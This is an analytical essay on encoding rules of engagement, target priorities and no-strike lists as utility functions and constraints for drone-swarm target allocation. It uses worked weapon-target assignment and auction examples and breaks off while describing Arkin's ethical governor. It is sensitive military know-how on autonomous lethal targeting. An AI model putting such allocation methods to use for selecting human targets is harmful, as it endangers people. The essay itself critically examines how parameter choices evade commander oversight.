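# Rules of Engagement and Commander Priorities as Utility Functions in Drone Swarm Target Allocation

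## What a commander fixes before launch and what the swarm settles afterwards

An armed drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft, some or all of them carrying weapons, that share information and divide work among themselves, so one person can command the group instead of piloting each aircraft. Part of that work is target allocation, which means deciding which drone attacks which target, how many drones to send to each, and which targets not to attack. Before launch, someone has to put the commander's priorities and restrictions into a form that software can apply, such as numbers, thresholds and forbidden areas. In flight, the drones' software works from these parameters, often with no link to a human.

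*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) lists four ways to allocate tasks within a swarm. A central planner can task every drone, or squad-level controllers can each task a few. The drones can also agree on a division of labour by voting or auction, or coordination can emerge as each drone reacts to its neighbours, as in a flock. Central planning needs a lot of bandwidth, but auctions can run on little. Scharre also notes that a human can give the swarm a broad task instead of a detailed plan, or change the goals and preferences built into the drones, for example by making targets attractive and threats repellent.

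Software represents attractiveness as a number, often using a utility function, which scores each possible allocation of drones to targets so that the swarm can prefer those with higher scores. In an auction, each drone calculates how much taking a given target would add to the score and announces that figure as its bid.

Jamming pushes commanders to make these choices before launch. It can cut both satellite navigation and the radio link, and an operator without a link cannot confirm, correct or call off anything. In the Ukrainian practice that Fink and Westlake (2026) describe in *NATO Drones*, software works out which drone is best placed to carry on, based on its location, payload and chances of survival, while a human confirms the target and decides whether to engage. Fink and Westlake develop such software, so their figure of more than 100,000 combat missions supported since April 2024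 is a maker's own count. It also does not separate missions by coordinated groups from missions by single drones. More useful than the figure is their warning that once communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct weak intelligence, and autonomy can speed up the consequences of bad information.

If a drone loses the radio link it needs for human confirmation, it can turn back, attack only targets a human has already selected, or continue and find its own. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, since replaced, required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lost communications not engage any target an authorized operator had not already selected. Russia seems to have gone further. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and dives on what it finds) that can reportedly select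 and engage targets without an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Each operator is also likely to have more machines to watch. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the announcement of a program that would put one person in charge of a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles.

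### The orders a commander already writes

Commanders had to control force at a distance long before swarms existed, and they do it with written orders. The broadest are the rules of engagement, which set when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, lists policy, operational and legal purposes for them. The policy purpose, which bears directly on swarms, is to convey national policy to commanders in the field, particularly where they may be unable to reach higher authority. The rules can be stricter than the law. A government may forbid attacks on a lawful target, or withhold a weapon, because it fears escalation or cares about world opinion.

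The same chapter distinguishes two grounds for opening fire, conduct and status. In self-defence, a unit responds to conduct, meaning a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, units may engage its members because of their status, without waiting for them to act, unless they are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness. Status is much easier to put into software because a sensor can match the outline of a vehicle type, although the outline doesn't show whether the crew is surrendering.

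Below the rules of engagement come the lists. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines the main ones:

- The joint prioritized target list holds the targets that the joint force commander has approved, and it amounts to a formal order to engage them. Each component of the force (air, land and so on) receives its own prioritized target list drawn from it.
- The restricted target list holds valid targets with conditions attached. An entry must state precisely what the restriction is, how long it lasts and who may lift it.
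- The no-strike list registers objects that international law or policy protects. An object can lose that protection, for instance when an enemy turns an empty hospital into a command post, but this takes sufficient intelligence and, for entries that came from the top of the alliance, approval to remove the object from the list before anyone engages it.

Two checks go with the lists. In target validation, operations staff lead a review of whether a proposed target fits the commander's objectives, international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources behind it are credible. Positive identification comes later, before a unit fires. It establishes with reasonable certainty, by eye, electronic signature or other technical means, that the object in view is a valid military objective. NATO divides it into function and location, so the object must be the right kind and in the right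 place.

### One radar through the NATO targeting cycle

Suppose an enemy has a mobile air-defence radar. Before any analyst looks for it, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, has approved the broad sets of targets that the operation may consider, including air defences, and the commander has issued objectives and guidance. Intelligence staff find the radar, record its identity, location, function, significance and description, and add it to a list of candidates. Other staff check that the evidence is accurate. A validation board, which the commander chairs with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff, then accepts the radar as a valid target. It may go on the list of validated targets or, if it stands beside a waterworks that the commander wants to spare, on the restricted list with a condition attached.

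Planners next work out which weapons would be effective against the radar and estimate the collateral damage. The commander ranks the radar against the other nominated targets and gives final approval. The target and its priority ranking are then passed to, for example, the air component. The crew assigned the mission must still positively identify the radar. After the strike, staff assess the damage and recommend either striking the radar again or removing it from the list.

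When a radar moves or appears unexpectedly, staff use a shorter process that NATO calls dynamic targeting. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Staff apply much the same criteria, but quickly and with less information on file.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes from this cycle that political, operational, intelligence and legal filters gradually narrow a pool of candidate targets, so selection is not a single choice. In a swarm, machines can therefore apply some of the filters while people apply the others. Sari finds automated tools in every stage of targeting, from discovery to execution, though no existing system runs the entire process. The trend is towards more of these tools. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a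 new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows greater use of AI in designating targets.

### When the weapon does some of the selecting

If a crew flies out to a particular radar and fires at it, people have selected the target. An autonomous weapon system takes over part of that selection. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines such a system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, according to the wording reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

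The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more weight on what triggers the strike. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines an autonomous weapon as one that a human activates and that then uses force when sensor readings match a generalized target profile, such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. This definition also covers landmines, which the states negotiating on autonomous weapons at the United Nations have left to an existing treaty. A swarm that searches an area, matches what it finds to a target profile and attacks is an autonomous weapon under both the American and the ICRC definitions.

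Decision-support software falls outside both. Project Maven, an American program, labels objects in video and satellite imagery for analysts, and a human makes at least one decision between its output and any use of force. A missile that flies to coordinates fixed in advance also falls outside both, since it does not select a target.

The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from the early 1990s, is an intermediate case. The commander chooses a type of radar and an area before launch, but not the individual radar to attack. The Harpy searches the area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match. According to Sari, the match then counts as both validation and approval to engage, whereas in the full NATO cycle a board validates the target and the commander approves the engagement. When several objects match at once, the system may also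 have to rank them. A swarm must also determine how many drones to assign to each one.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than the definitions suggest. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation seems to be a specific target group selected by an operator, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still engaging the group a human selected or have begun to select targets themselves, and the 2023 directive does not settle the question. Policy can also change a weapon's category without any change in the hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, but an operator reportedly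 makes the final call in the field. The American definitions may also change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline.

### From orders to parameters

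Whoever prepares a swarm has to turn the commander's rules of engagement and priorities into quantities and conditions that a program can compute. Most of the restrictions are either hard or soft constraints. A hard constraint rules out an allocation regardless of its utility, while a soft constraint subtracts a penalty from the utility that a large enough gain can outweigh.

| On paper | In the software | Effect on an allocation |
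|---|---|---|
| Priority (prioritized target list) | Target value: a number for what destroying a target of this type is worth | Raises the utility of sending drones there |
| Prohibition (no-strike list, areas off limits) | Hard constraint | Rules the allocation out at any utility |
| Condition on a valid target (restricted target list) | Hard constraint tied to a time, place or weapon | Rules the allocation out while the condition applies |
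| Engagement criterion (positive identification) | Threshold: the least acceptable match between sensor readings and target profile | Keeps an object out of the pool until the match is good enough |
| Collateral limit | Cost (soft constraint) or cap (hard constraint) | Lowers the utility, or rules out anything above the cap |

Rules of engagement have no separate row because they contribute to every row. For example, an order not to fire on bridges becomes a prohibition, and an order to fire only after visual recognition becomes a criterion.

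Validation is missing for a different reason. It is a judgement about one object, based on evidence about that object, so no board can validate a radar that nobody has found yet. A commander can approve only a type of target beforehand, and the target profile stores the description of that type. Removing an entry from NATO's no-strike list presents the same difficulty, because people must review fresh intelligence and agree to the removal, and a drone without a link cannot contact them.

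Even when a row looks like a plain transcription of the order, somebody has to add something the order left out. A list can rank radars above trucks without specifying by how much, but target values have to specify it. A sufficiently valuable target can outweigh a collateral limit entered as a penalty, but not one entered as a cap. The written order may not specify which the commander intended, so a staff officer or an engineer may end up making the choice.

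Now consider the radar case with a swarm, assuming that all the drones share the same information. The commander has approved a table that sets a high value for radars of this type, a low value for trucks, a boundary around a town, a threshold for the match and a cap on expected civilian harm. The drones launch, and jamming cuts the link. Forty minutes later, two drones dive on a radar that no analyst had listed, a third heads for another radar further away, and a column of trucks drives on untouched. The commander approved every entry in the table, but the swarm combined those entries with sensor data to calculate which particular objects to strike and when. Lawyers dispute whether this makes one attack or three. In the ICRC's view, the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target. Only the commander wanted those radars destroyed, yet the commander had never heard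 of either of them. This leaves open the question of who decided on the strikes.

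## Target priorities as values and bids

In the radar example, the commander approved a table with a high value for radars and a low one for trucks. Software cannot calculate with "high" and "low", so someone has to replace the words with numbers. Those numbers determine which target comes first, how many drones go to it before any go to the second, and whether some targets get no drones at all.

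### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers call the underlying calculation the weapon-target assignment problem. It starts from a set of weapons, a set of targets, a value for each target and a kill probability for each pairing, meaning the chance that this weapon destroys that target. The aim is to find the allocation that leaves the least expected value standing. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, trace this way of framing it to a 1958 paper by Manne. For a swarm in which each drone can attack once, the problem is:

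minimize Σⱼ vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that drone i destroys it. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if drone i attacks target j and 0 otherwise, and each drone may attack at most one target. If the drones fail independently, the product is the probability that every drone sent to target j fails. Multiplying it by vⱼ gives the target's expected surviving value, and the sum adds these values over all targets.

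*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) maximizes expected damage instead of minimizing expected surviving value. Both objectives give the same allocation because the value destroyed and the value surviving always add up to the same total. Expected damage is more convenient as a utility function because higher is better.

Suppose three identical drones can be sent against an air-defence radar worth 13 and two trucks worth 4 each. A drone has a 0.6 chance of destroying the radar and a 0.8 chance of destroying a truck. Sending one drone to each target leaves an expected surviving value of 13 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.8. Sending two to the radar and one to a truck leaves 13 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.2 + 4 = 6.88, so the first allocation is slightly better.

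A computer can check every allocation of three drones in an instant, but if 20 drones each pick one of 20 targets, there are about 10²⁶ allocations. As Mammadov and colleagues note, Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Swarm software therefore usually builds an allocation in small steps and accepts a good one without proving it is the best.

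### What one more drone adds

The usual small step is to calculate the marginal return, which is how much one more drone would add. It equals the target's value, times the probability that the target survives the drones already on their way, times the new drone's kill probability. The first drone on the radar adds 13 × 0.6 = 7.8. A second drone matters only if the first one fails, so it adds 13 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 3.12, and a third adds about 1.25. The first drone on a truck adds 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The three largest gains come from sending one drone to each target, so the drones attack A, B and C.

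If the radar's value rises from 13 to 14, the second drone on the radar adds 3.36, which is more than the 3.2 from a truck. Two drones then go to the radar, one goes to a truck, and none goes to the other truck. The chance of a successful hit on the radar rises from 0.6 to 0.84, while the expected number of destroyed trucks falls from 1.6 to 0.8. In both cases, the commander ranks the radar first and the two trucks equally behind it.

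### Why a ranking does not fix an allocation

A prioritized target list is what the *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) calls an ordinal scale, which ranks targets without specifying how much more one matters than another. A utility function must also specify the targets' relative values, so that a better chance of destroying one target can be weighed against giving up another entirely.

In the example, any radar value above 4 is consistent with the ranking. Up to 13⅓, one drone goes to each target. Between 13⅓ and 33⅓, two drones go to the radar and one truck is left unattacked. Above 33⅓, all three go to the radar and both trucks are left unattacked. The same ranking can therefore produce three different allocations. Only the ratio between the values matters, since doubling all of them doesn't change the allocation. The commander would have to say whether a radar is worth more than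 three and a third trucks, which few commanders have ever had to do.

A complete set of target values does not determine the allocation, which depends just as much on the kill probabilities. Suppose the radar's value stays at 13 and an engineer lowers the kill probability against trucks from 0.8 to 0.75. Sending a drone to a truck now adds 3.0, less than the 3.12 from sending a second drone to the radar, so one truck is not attacked. The revision has the same effect as raising the radar's value from 13 to 14, but it is a technical estimate that nobody would normally bring to the commander.

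The cost of a drone sets another exchange rate, between drones and target value, and target lists don't include it. Mammadov and colleagues add the cost of each weapon used to the value of the surviving targets and minimize the total, so a drone attacks only if it would reduce the surviving value by more than it costs. If each drone costs 3.3 and the radar is worth 13, one drone attacks the radar and the other two stay back. Once drones have a cost, the absolute size of the target values also matters, because doubling them without changing the drone's cost would make the other two worth sending as well.

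### Where the values come from

Recent research on assignment algorithms mostly does not need realistic values. Mammadov and colleagues describe a target's weight as its strategic importance and generate the weights at random in their simulations. Random weights are a sensible way to compare algorithms, since a good algorithm should work for any values. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models* treats the value, which it calls the target's "cost", as a coefficient that the user supplies.

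*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulates drones that intercept an incoming swarm, with a central coordinator proposing which interceptor takes which intruder. Every intruder is worth 1. A second interceptor on the same intruder adds 0.1, a third adds 0.01, and distance subtracts at most 0.25. These values have the same effect as a commander's order to cover every intruder before doubling up on any, because even the most distant uncovered intruder is worth 0.75, while a second interceptor adds at most 0.1.

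The discount of 0.1 also implies a kill probability of 0.9, because in the weapon-target formula a second weapon with the same kill probability p adds (1 − p) times as much value as the first. The radar in the example, with a kill probability of 0.6, has a discount of 0.4. Giving every intruder the same value is also a judgement. It suits a defence in which any intruder that gets through is equally bad, but is less suitable if some are heading for a command post and others for an empty depot.

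The US Air Force guide is older but more informative about values that military staff have worked out. It describes an annual analysis of non-nuclear munitions that sets the value of a tank platoon at 1 and expresses every other target's value relative to it. Several analysts assess the values independently, and the final value is the weighted geometric mean of their assessments. The analysis uses one set of values for the first ten days of the war, another for the next twenty and a third for the rest.

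Averaging analysts' values is reasonable, but the type of average can change which targets the drones attack. Suppose two equally weighted analysts agree that a truck is worth 4 but value the radar at 8 and 22. The geometric mean for the radar is about 13.3, just under the threshold of 13⅓, so the drones attack both trucks. The arithmetic mean is 15, which is above it, so they attack only one.

The guide also gives an example of using a weighted sum to plan an attack on an airfield. Planners first divide 100 points among three objectives, with 50 for destroying aircraft, 30 for cutting runways and 20 for destroying support facilities. They then divide another 100 points among the target types within each objective. For destroying aircraft, aircraft in shelters get 80 and aircraft in the open get 20. Planners multiply the two numbers to get a weight for each type of target, then multiply that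 weight by the probability of damage to score each option.

Before the final step, the planners adjust for the number of entries under each objective. Support facilities have three entries and aircraft have two, so support facilities receive a larger factor. Sheltered aircraft have five times the weight of the early-warning radar before the adjustment and about 3.3 times afterwards. The commander's figures of 50, 30 and 20 have not changed, but the ratio has fallen by a third because of how finely the planners divided up the airfield. It would have been different again if they had listed fuel and ammunition as a single entry.

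The guide says that much of targeting concerns value choices that people can put into words but that are "extremely difficult to express in the languages of mathematics or the computer". It also lists an advantage of trying: models make the participants state their values and assumptions explicitly. This counts in favour of utility functions, because an officer can read the number 14 and object to it. If a staff holds its exchange rates only as intuitions, its members may never notice that they disagree.

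### How drones turn marginal returns into bids

A swarm without a central planner has to allocate targets by exchanging messages. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two auction algorithms that later work often builds on. *Consensus-Based Auctions for Decentralized Task Assignment* (Brunet, 2008) describes the steps in detail.

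In the simpler one, the consensus-based auction algorithm, each drone records the highest bid it knows of for every target. An unassigned drone considers the targets where its own score would beat that bid, and bids on the one it scores highest. Neighbouring drones then exchange records and keep the higher bid for each target. A drone that finds it has been outbid starts bidding again. Brunet proves that the outcome is the same as if a central planner had repeatedly picked the highest score in a table of drones and targets, then crossed out that drone and that target. On a fixed network, the number of rounds is at most the number of assignments times the number of relays between the two most distant drones.

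The second algorithm, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, is for vehicles that can carry out several tasks in turn. Each drone builds an ordered bundle by repeatedly adding the task that raises its total score the most, and it bids the size of that increase. If another drone outbids it for a task, it must also release every task it added later, because it calculated those bids assuming it would also do the lost one. A drone that destroys itself in its attack can do only one task, and Mammadov and colleagues point out that with single assignments the bundle algorithm reduces to the simpler auction.

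Neither algorithm, in its original form, can send two drones to one target, so in the example either would send one drone each to A, B and C whether the radar was worth 13, 14 or 1,400. Whoever picks the algorithm can therefore cancel a distinction that the commander deliberately put into the values.

Mammadov and colleagues designed theirs to lift this restriction. In each round, every drone lists the changes to its own assignment that would improve the total and bids the marginal return of each. The drones relay these lists until they all hold the same complete set, then sort the bids by size. They accept the largest bid and delete every other bid that involves the same weapon or a target affected by the change, because those bids are now out of date. They repeat this with the remaining bids until none are left. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains from the accepted bids add up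 exactly, so the drones can safely make several changes at once. The rounds continue until no single change would improve the total.

With the radar at 14 and no cost for using a drone, the auction runs as follows:

1. All three drones bid 8.4 for the radar and 3.2 for each truck. One wins the radar, and the other two take a truck each.
2. Each of the two drones on trucks offers to switch to the radar. The switch gains 3.36 there and loses 3.2 on the truck, so each bids 0.16. The bids conflict, and only one can win. The truck that the winner leaves behind escapes.
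3. No drone can improve the total any further, and the auction ends.

The outcome also depends on the number of rounds. Radio transmissions can give away a drone's position, so Mammadov and colleagues let users stop the auction early. If the auction in this example stops after the first round, the drones attack both trucks, as they would if the radar were valued at 13. The commander's extra point has no effect unless the drones exchange messages a second time.

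The two bids of 0.16 are equal, so a tie-breaking rule has to decide which truck escapes. For a drone choosing between equally good targets, Brunet suggests choosing at random or by the order of the targets' identifiers. For drones with equal bids, Brunet suggests adding a small random number to each bid or comparing the drones' identification numbers. The whole fleet has to break ties between drones in the same way, or the drones would disagree about which one had won. These rules are sensible engineering, but when the tie is between two trucks with people in them, an identification number determines which crew the swarm attacks, and nobody at command made that choice.

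Exact ties are probably rare outside worked examples. If one drone had a slightly better angle on truck B, with a kill probability of 0.81, B would add 3.24 and C 3.2. The allocation would then need no tie-break, but it would still depend on a difference the commander did not choose.

### What the 50% guarantee covers

The two algorithms of Choi and colleagues guarantee a total score of at least half the best possible. Brunet gives an example in which the total can be brought arbitrarily close to that half. One drone scores 1 on the first target and 0.99 on the second, while another scores 0.99 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The highest score is 1, so the first drone takes the first target and the other drone gets the second, for a total of 1.01. The opposite assignment would total 1.98.

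Typical results are much better. Brunet ran 500 random cases for each combination of up to 40 drones and 40 tasks, and the auction's average shortfall stayed below 6%. *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar figure for the bundle algorithm, within 93% of the optimum in tests. Mammadov and colleagues tried the newer algorithm on problems with two to five targets, small enough to solve exactly, and it came very close to the optimum in one or two rounds. All of these results are averages or medians over randomly generated cases, so they give weaker assurance than a bound that holds for every case.

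The guarantee also depends on diminishing returns, or submodularity: taking on one task must never make another more valuable. The weapon-target formula has this property because each further drone assigned to a target has less surviving value left to destroy. Many other scoring rules lack it. In *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions*, Johnson, Choi and colleagues (2017) give the example of two tasks that are close together but far from the drone. Once the drone commits to one, the other's score rises because reaching it takes little extra fuel. They show that auctions of this type may then produce arbitrarily bad allocations or never finish. In their smallest case, two drones repeat the same cycle indefinitely, in which each bids on a pair of tasks, loses one of them, withdraws and starts again.

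A commander's priorities can also break the condition. Suppose an enemy can supply its troops over either of two bridges, so that destroying one achieves little but destroying both achieves a lot. The second bridge becomes more valuable once the first is a target. A table with a separate value for each bridge cannot express this, and a utility function that can falls outside the guarantee. Johnson and colleagues' algorithm alters the bids that the drones share so that returns appear to diminish. This ensures that the auction ends for any deterministic scoring rule, but for some of those rules it does not guarantee a good allocation.

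Scores must also stay stable while the drones bid. Brunet warns that if they fluctuate, drones may keep outbidding one another. The auction still settles if each drone's bid for a task never rises and the drones' bids for that task stay in the same order. Scores based on sensor readings do not naturally meet these conditions. Bertuccelli and colleagues study the case where noise makes a target's identity, and therefore its score, uncertain. Assignments can then flip back and forth, which they call churning. In the radar example, suppose the object is worth 14 if it is a radar and nothing if it is not. Raising the certainty that it is a radar from 95% to 96% raises its expected value from 13.3 to 13.44, which is enough to switch the drones from attacking both trucks to letting one escape.

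A guarantee of one half is also loose. With the radar valued at 14, the best allocation scores 14.96, but sending one drone to the radar and leaving the other two idle scores 8.4, which is still more than half. More importantly, the guarantee measures an allocation against the utility function, so it is no evidence that the utility function matches what the commander wanted.

### Rules that need fewer exchange rates

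A commander who distrusts exchange rates can ask for a different rule, such as strict priority, where the swarm does as much as it can about the first target before it considers the second. This rule needs only the ranking, but it works badly with weapons that can miss. Each additional drone raises the chance of destroying the radar, from 0.6 to 0.84 to 0.936, but the chance never reaches 1. Taken literally, strict priority therefore sends all three drones to the radar, and it would send a hundred if the swarm had them. This amounts to setting the exchange rate at infinity, which hardly anyone who ranks targets intends.

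Another option is to go down the list and send one drone to each target until the drones run out. This also needs only the ranking, and it assigns one drone each to A, B and C. Strict priority keeps adding drones to the top target without limit, whereas this method stops too early, leaving the radar a 40% chance of surviving however important it is and however many drones are left over.

A third approach is to set a required kill probability for each target. If the requirement is 0.8, the radar needs two drones and each truck needs one. Officers may find this probability easier to judge than a ratio between radars and trucks, because it concerns one target at a time. The swarm can also stop assigning drones to a target once the requirement is met. But a small increase in the requirement can mean another drone is needed. Two drones are enough for 0.84 on the radar, but 0.85 takes three. Meeting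 0.8 on all three targets would take four drones, and the swarm has only three, so it still needs a ranking to decide which requirement to leave unmet.

| Rule | What it needs besides the ranking | Where the three drones go |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, radar worth 13 | Target values and kill probabilities | Radar, truck, truck |
| Weighted sum, radar worth 14 | Target values and kill probabilities | Radar, radar, one truck |
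| Strict priority | Nothing | Radar, radar, radar |
| One drone per target, in order | Nothing | Radar, truck, truck |
| Kill probability of 0.8 per target, in order | Required and actual kill probabilities | Radar, radar, one truck |

The rules sometimes produce the same allocation, but for different reasons, and their allocations differ when the situation changes. If the swarm finds a second radar, the 0.8 rule sends two drones to the first radar, one to the second, and none to the trucks. A weighted sum with each radar worth 13 sends one drone to each radar and one to a truck. The choice among these rules is part of the commander's priorities, but a ranked list does not include it. Adding an order between the trucks to the 0.8 rule would at least remove the tie-break, because someone would have to write down which truck comes first or admit that there was no reason to prefer either.

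### Priorities in artillery software and in gliding bombs

Armies had software that applied a commander's priorities before they had drone swarms. The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) helps US forces plan and coordinate fire from guns, rockets, ships and aircraft. Its priorities begin with a staff procedure. *Target Value Analysis*, an appendix to a military manual, describes this procedure as a tool for focusing a commander's search for targets and setting priorities for engaging them, based on which losses would hurt the enemy most. A handbook page hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) states that AFATDS will "automatically implement detailed commander's guidance" in targeting and target value analysis, among other tasks. According to FAS's *Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, the system then matches the criteria for attacking a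 target to the most effective weapon available at the lowest level of command.

A 1995 article from ALSA, a US centre for doctrine shared between the services, follows one request through the system. An intelligence source reports a high-payoff target, such as a surface-to-surface missile, and the report passes digitally to AFATDS at corps headquarters, which automatically begins coordinating the response. These descriptions cover the software's inputs and outputs but give no formula for the ranking, so an outsider cannot tell whether a high-payoff target always comes first or carries a weight that several lesser targets could together outweigh.

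The Golden Horde program moved the priorities into the weapons. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) dates the first test to 15 December 2020, but *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021), a story from the squadron that flew it, gives 13 December. An F-16 released two small guided bombs, which established a radio link to exchange data and detected a GPS jammer with their seekers. The bombs checked the jammer against rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded beforehand and determined that it was not the highest-priority target. They then worked together to identify the two highest-priority targets.

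The bombs hit neither target. Someone had loaded the weapon software incorrectly, so the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and both bombs flew to a fail-safe location. The allocation seems to have worked as intended, but the bombs did not carry it out. Later tests were larger. AFRL (2021) reports that two F-16s released a total of six bombs in May 2021, and that the program met all three objectives for that flight.

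AFRL's account mentions priorities, not values. Assigning two bombs to two top targets requires only a ranked list and a rule of one bomb per target, so the test may not have involved weighing one target's value against another's. The bombs chose from a playbook of approved group behaviours rather than searching freely for the best score, and the swarm can switch each behaviour on or off when certain conditions hold. Janes reports that the system can select only from these plays and cannot violate the rules of engagement it has been given. That assurance depends on correct loading, which failed in the first test.

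AFRL also changes the meaning of "rules of engagement", using the term for a set of constraints in a file, which the bombs used to determine the jammer's priority. It calls the weapons semi-autonomous because they keep to those rules and to the approved plays, but under the Pentagon's directive that label depends on whether an operator selected the targets. A weapon could follow every preloaded rule and still choose a target that no operator had selected.

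## No-strike lists and boundaries as hard constraints

Target values let a swarm trade one target against another. A no-strike list is supposed to take some trades off the table, so that no value placed on a radar could ever justify bombing the hospital beside it. A hard constraint does this by removing allocations from the set the swarm may choose from. If A is the set of all possible allocations and F is the part of it that breaks no rule, the swarm solves:

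maximize U(a) over all a in F

With a soft constraint, every allocation stays available and the swarm solves:

maximize U(a) − λ × g(a) over all a in A

Here g(a) counts the violations in an allocation, and λ is the penalty for each one.

### A prohibition with a price

Suppose the radar from the earlier example is parked against the wall of a clinic on the no-strike list, so any attack on the radar would also hit the clinic. The two trucks, worth 4 each, are elsewhere. Someone enters the prohibition as a penalty of 10 for each drone that attacks the radar. With the radar worth 13, the first drone would add 7.8 but incur a penalty of 10, so the swarm sends all three drones to the trucks.

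Later that day the staff raise the radar's value to 20. The first drone on the radar now adds 12, which leaves a net gain of 2. The third drone's only other use, as the second drone on a truck, would add 0.64. The swarm therefore attacks the radar and hits the clinic, although nobody changed the entry for the clinic. The officer who raised the radar's value may not have known that the clinic was there.

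The problem gets worse if the software applies the penalty once for the clinic instead of once per drone. A second drone on the radar then adds 4.8 with no further penalty, which beats the 3.2 from a truck, so two drones go to the radar. Because the marginal return rises from 2 for the first drone to 4.8 for the second, returns no longer diminish, and the auction loses its guarantee of at least half the best possible score.

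Doubt about whether an object is still protected also lowers the expected penalty for striking it. If the software estimates only a 10% chance that the building is still a clinic, the expected penalty falls from 10 to 1, and the radar is worth attacking even at its old value of 13. Under NATO's procedure for removing an entry, by contrast, an object stays protected when its status is in doubt.

A larger penalty would make the soft constraint behave like a hard one, but only for the current target values. The radar and trucks are now worth 28 together, so no gain could outweigh a penalty of 30. If someone adds a target or raises a value, 30 may no longer be enough, so somebody has to check the penalty against the whole table after every change.

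One practical advantage of penalties is that the software always returns an answer. Hard constraints may leave no permitted allocation if another rule requires every drone to attack something. For a weapon, that is a reason to always allow "hold back" as a choice rather than to soften the prohibition. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) object to reward-based robots on similar grounds, because the reward for a mission goal may outweigh ethical behaviour, especially if the robot has learned its rewards and policies from data.

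### Coordinates, areas, types and permissions

| Form of constraint | What removes an allocation | What the drones must get right in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Listed coordinates with a buffer | The aim point is within a set distance of a listed point | Their own position and the target's |
| Area, with or without a time window | The aim point is outside a permitted area, or inside a prohibited one during set hours | Both positions and the time |
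| Protected type of object | The object appears to be a hospital, a place of worship and so on | What the object is |
| Prior permission | Nobody with the authority has approved the attack | Whether an approval has arrived |

In an auction, a drone applies these conditions before it bids, so a forbidden target receives no bids, however valuable it is. A condition can also depend on the weapon. If an order allows only small warheads near a waterworks, only drones carrying small warheads can bid for targets there.

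Someone has to choose the size of the buffer. If the list stores a hospital as a single point at its gate and the wards extend 250 metres behind it, a 100-metre buffer leaves most of the patients outside. A wider buffer protects them but also rules out more lawful targets. One check is not enough when targets move. A truck can be outside the buffer when a drone wins the bidding and inside it when the drone arrives, so the software has to keep checking until the drone can no longer turn away.

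Prohibited and permitted areas have opposite defaults. If planners draw only prohibited areas, the swarm is allowed to attack anywhere they did not think to exclude. If they draw a permitted area, a hospital that everyone forgot is still safe if it lies outside that area. A rule against attacking protected types of object could also protect a forgotten hospital inside the area, but only if the drones can recognise it, which raises all the difficulties of matching objects to profiles.

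The requirement for permission is the hardest of these to enforce once the link fails, because a jammed drone cannot request permission. If the software treats silence as refusal, the requirement becomes a prohibition for the rest of the flight, but if it treats silence as consent after a delay, the requirement disappears when the commander can no longer intervene.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described the ethical governor, a prototype that enforces such constraints on a robot's use of lethal force. The US Army Research Office funded the work. They named the prototype after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and does not look for targets itself.

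Each constraint is a record with a type (forbidding or obligating), an origin, a plain-language description, an on/off switch and a logical formula. For example, the formula for cultural property is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Long-term memory holds constraints from the laws of war, which require two keys to change, and short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Operators can use the switch to override a constraint, so the governor restricts the robot more than it restricts them.

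When the robot proposes to fire, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is in a designated kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
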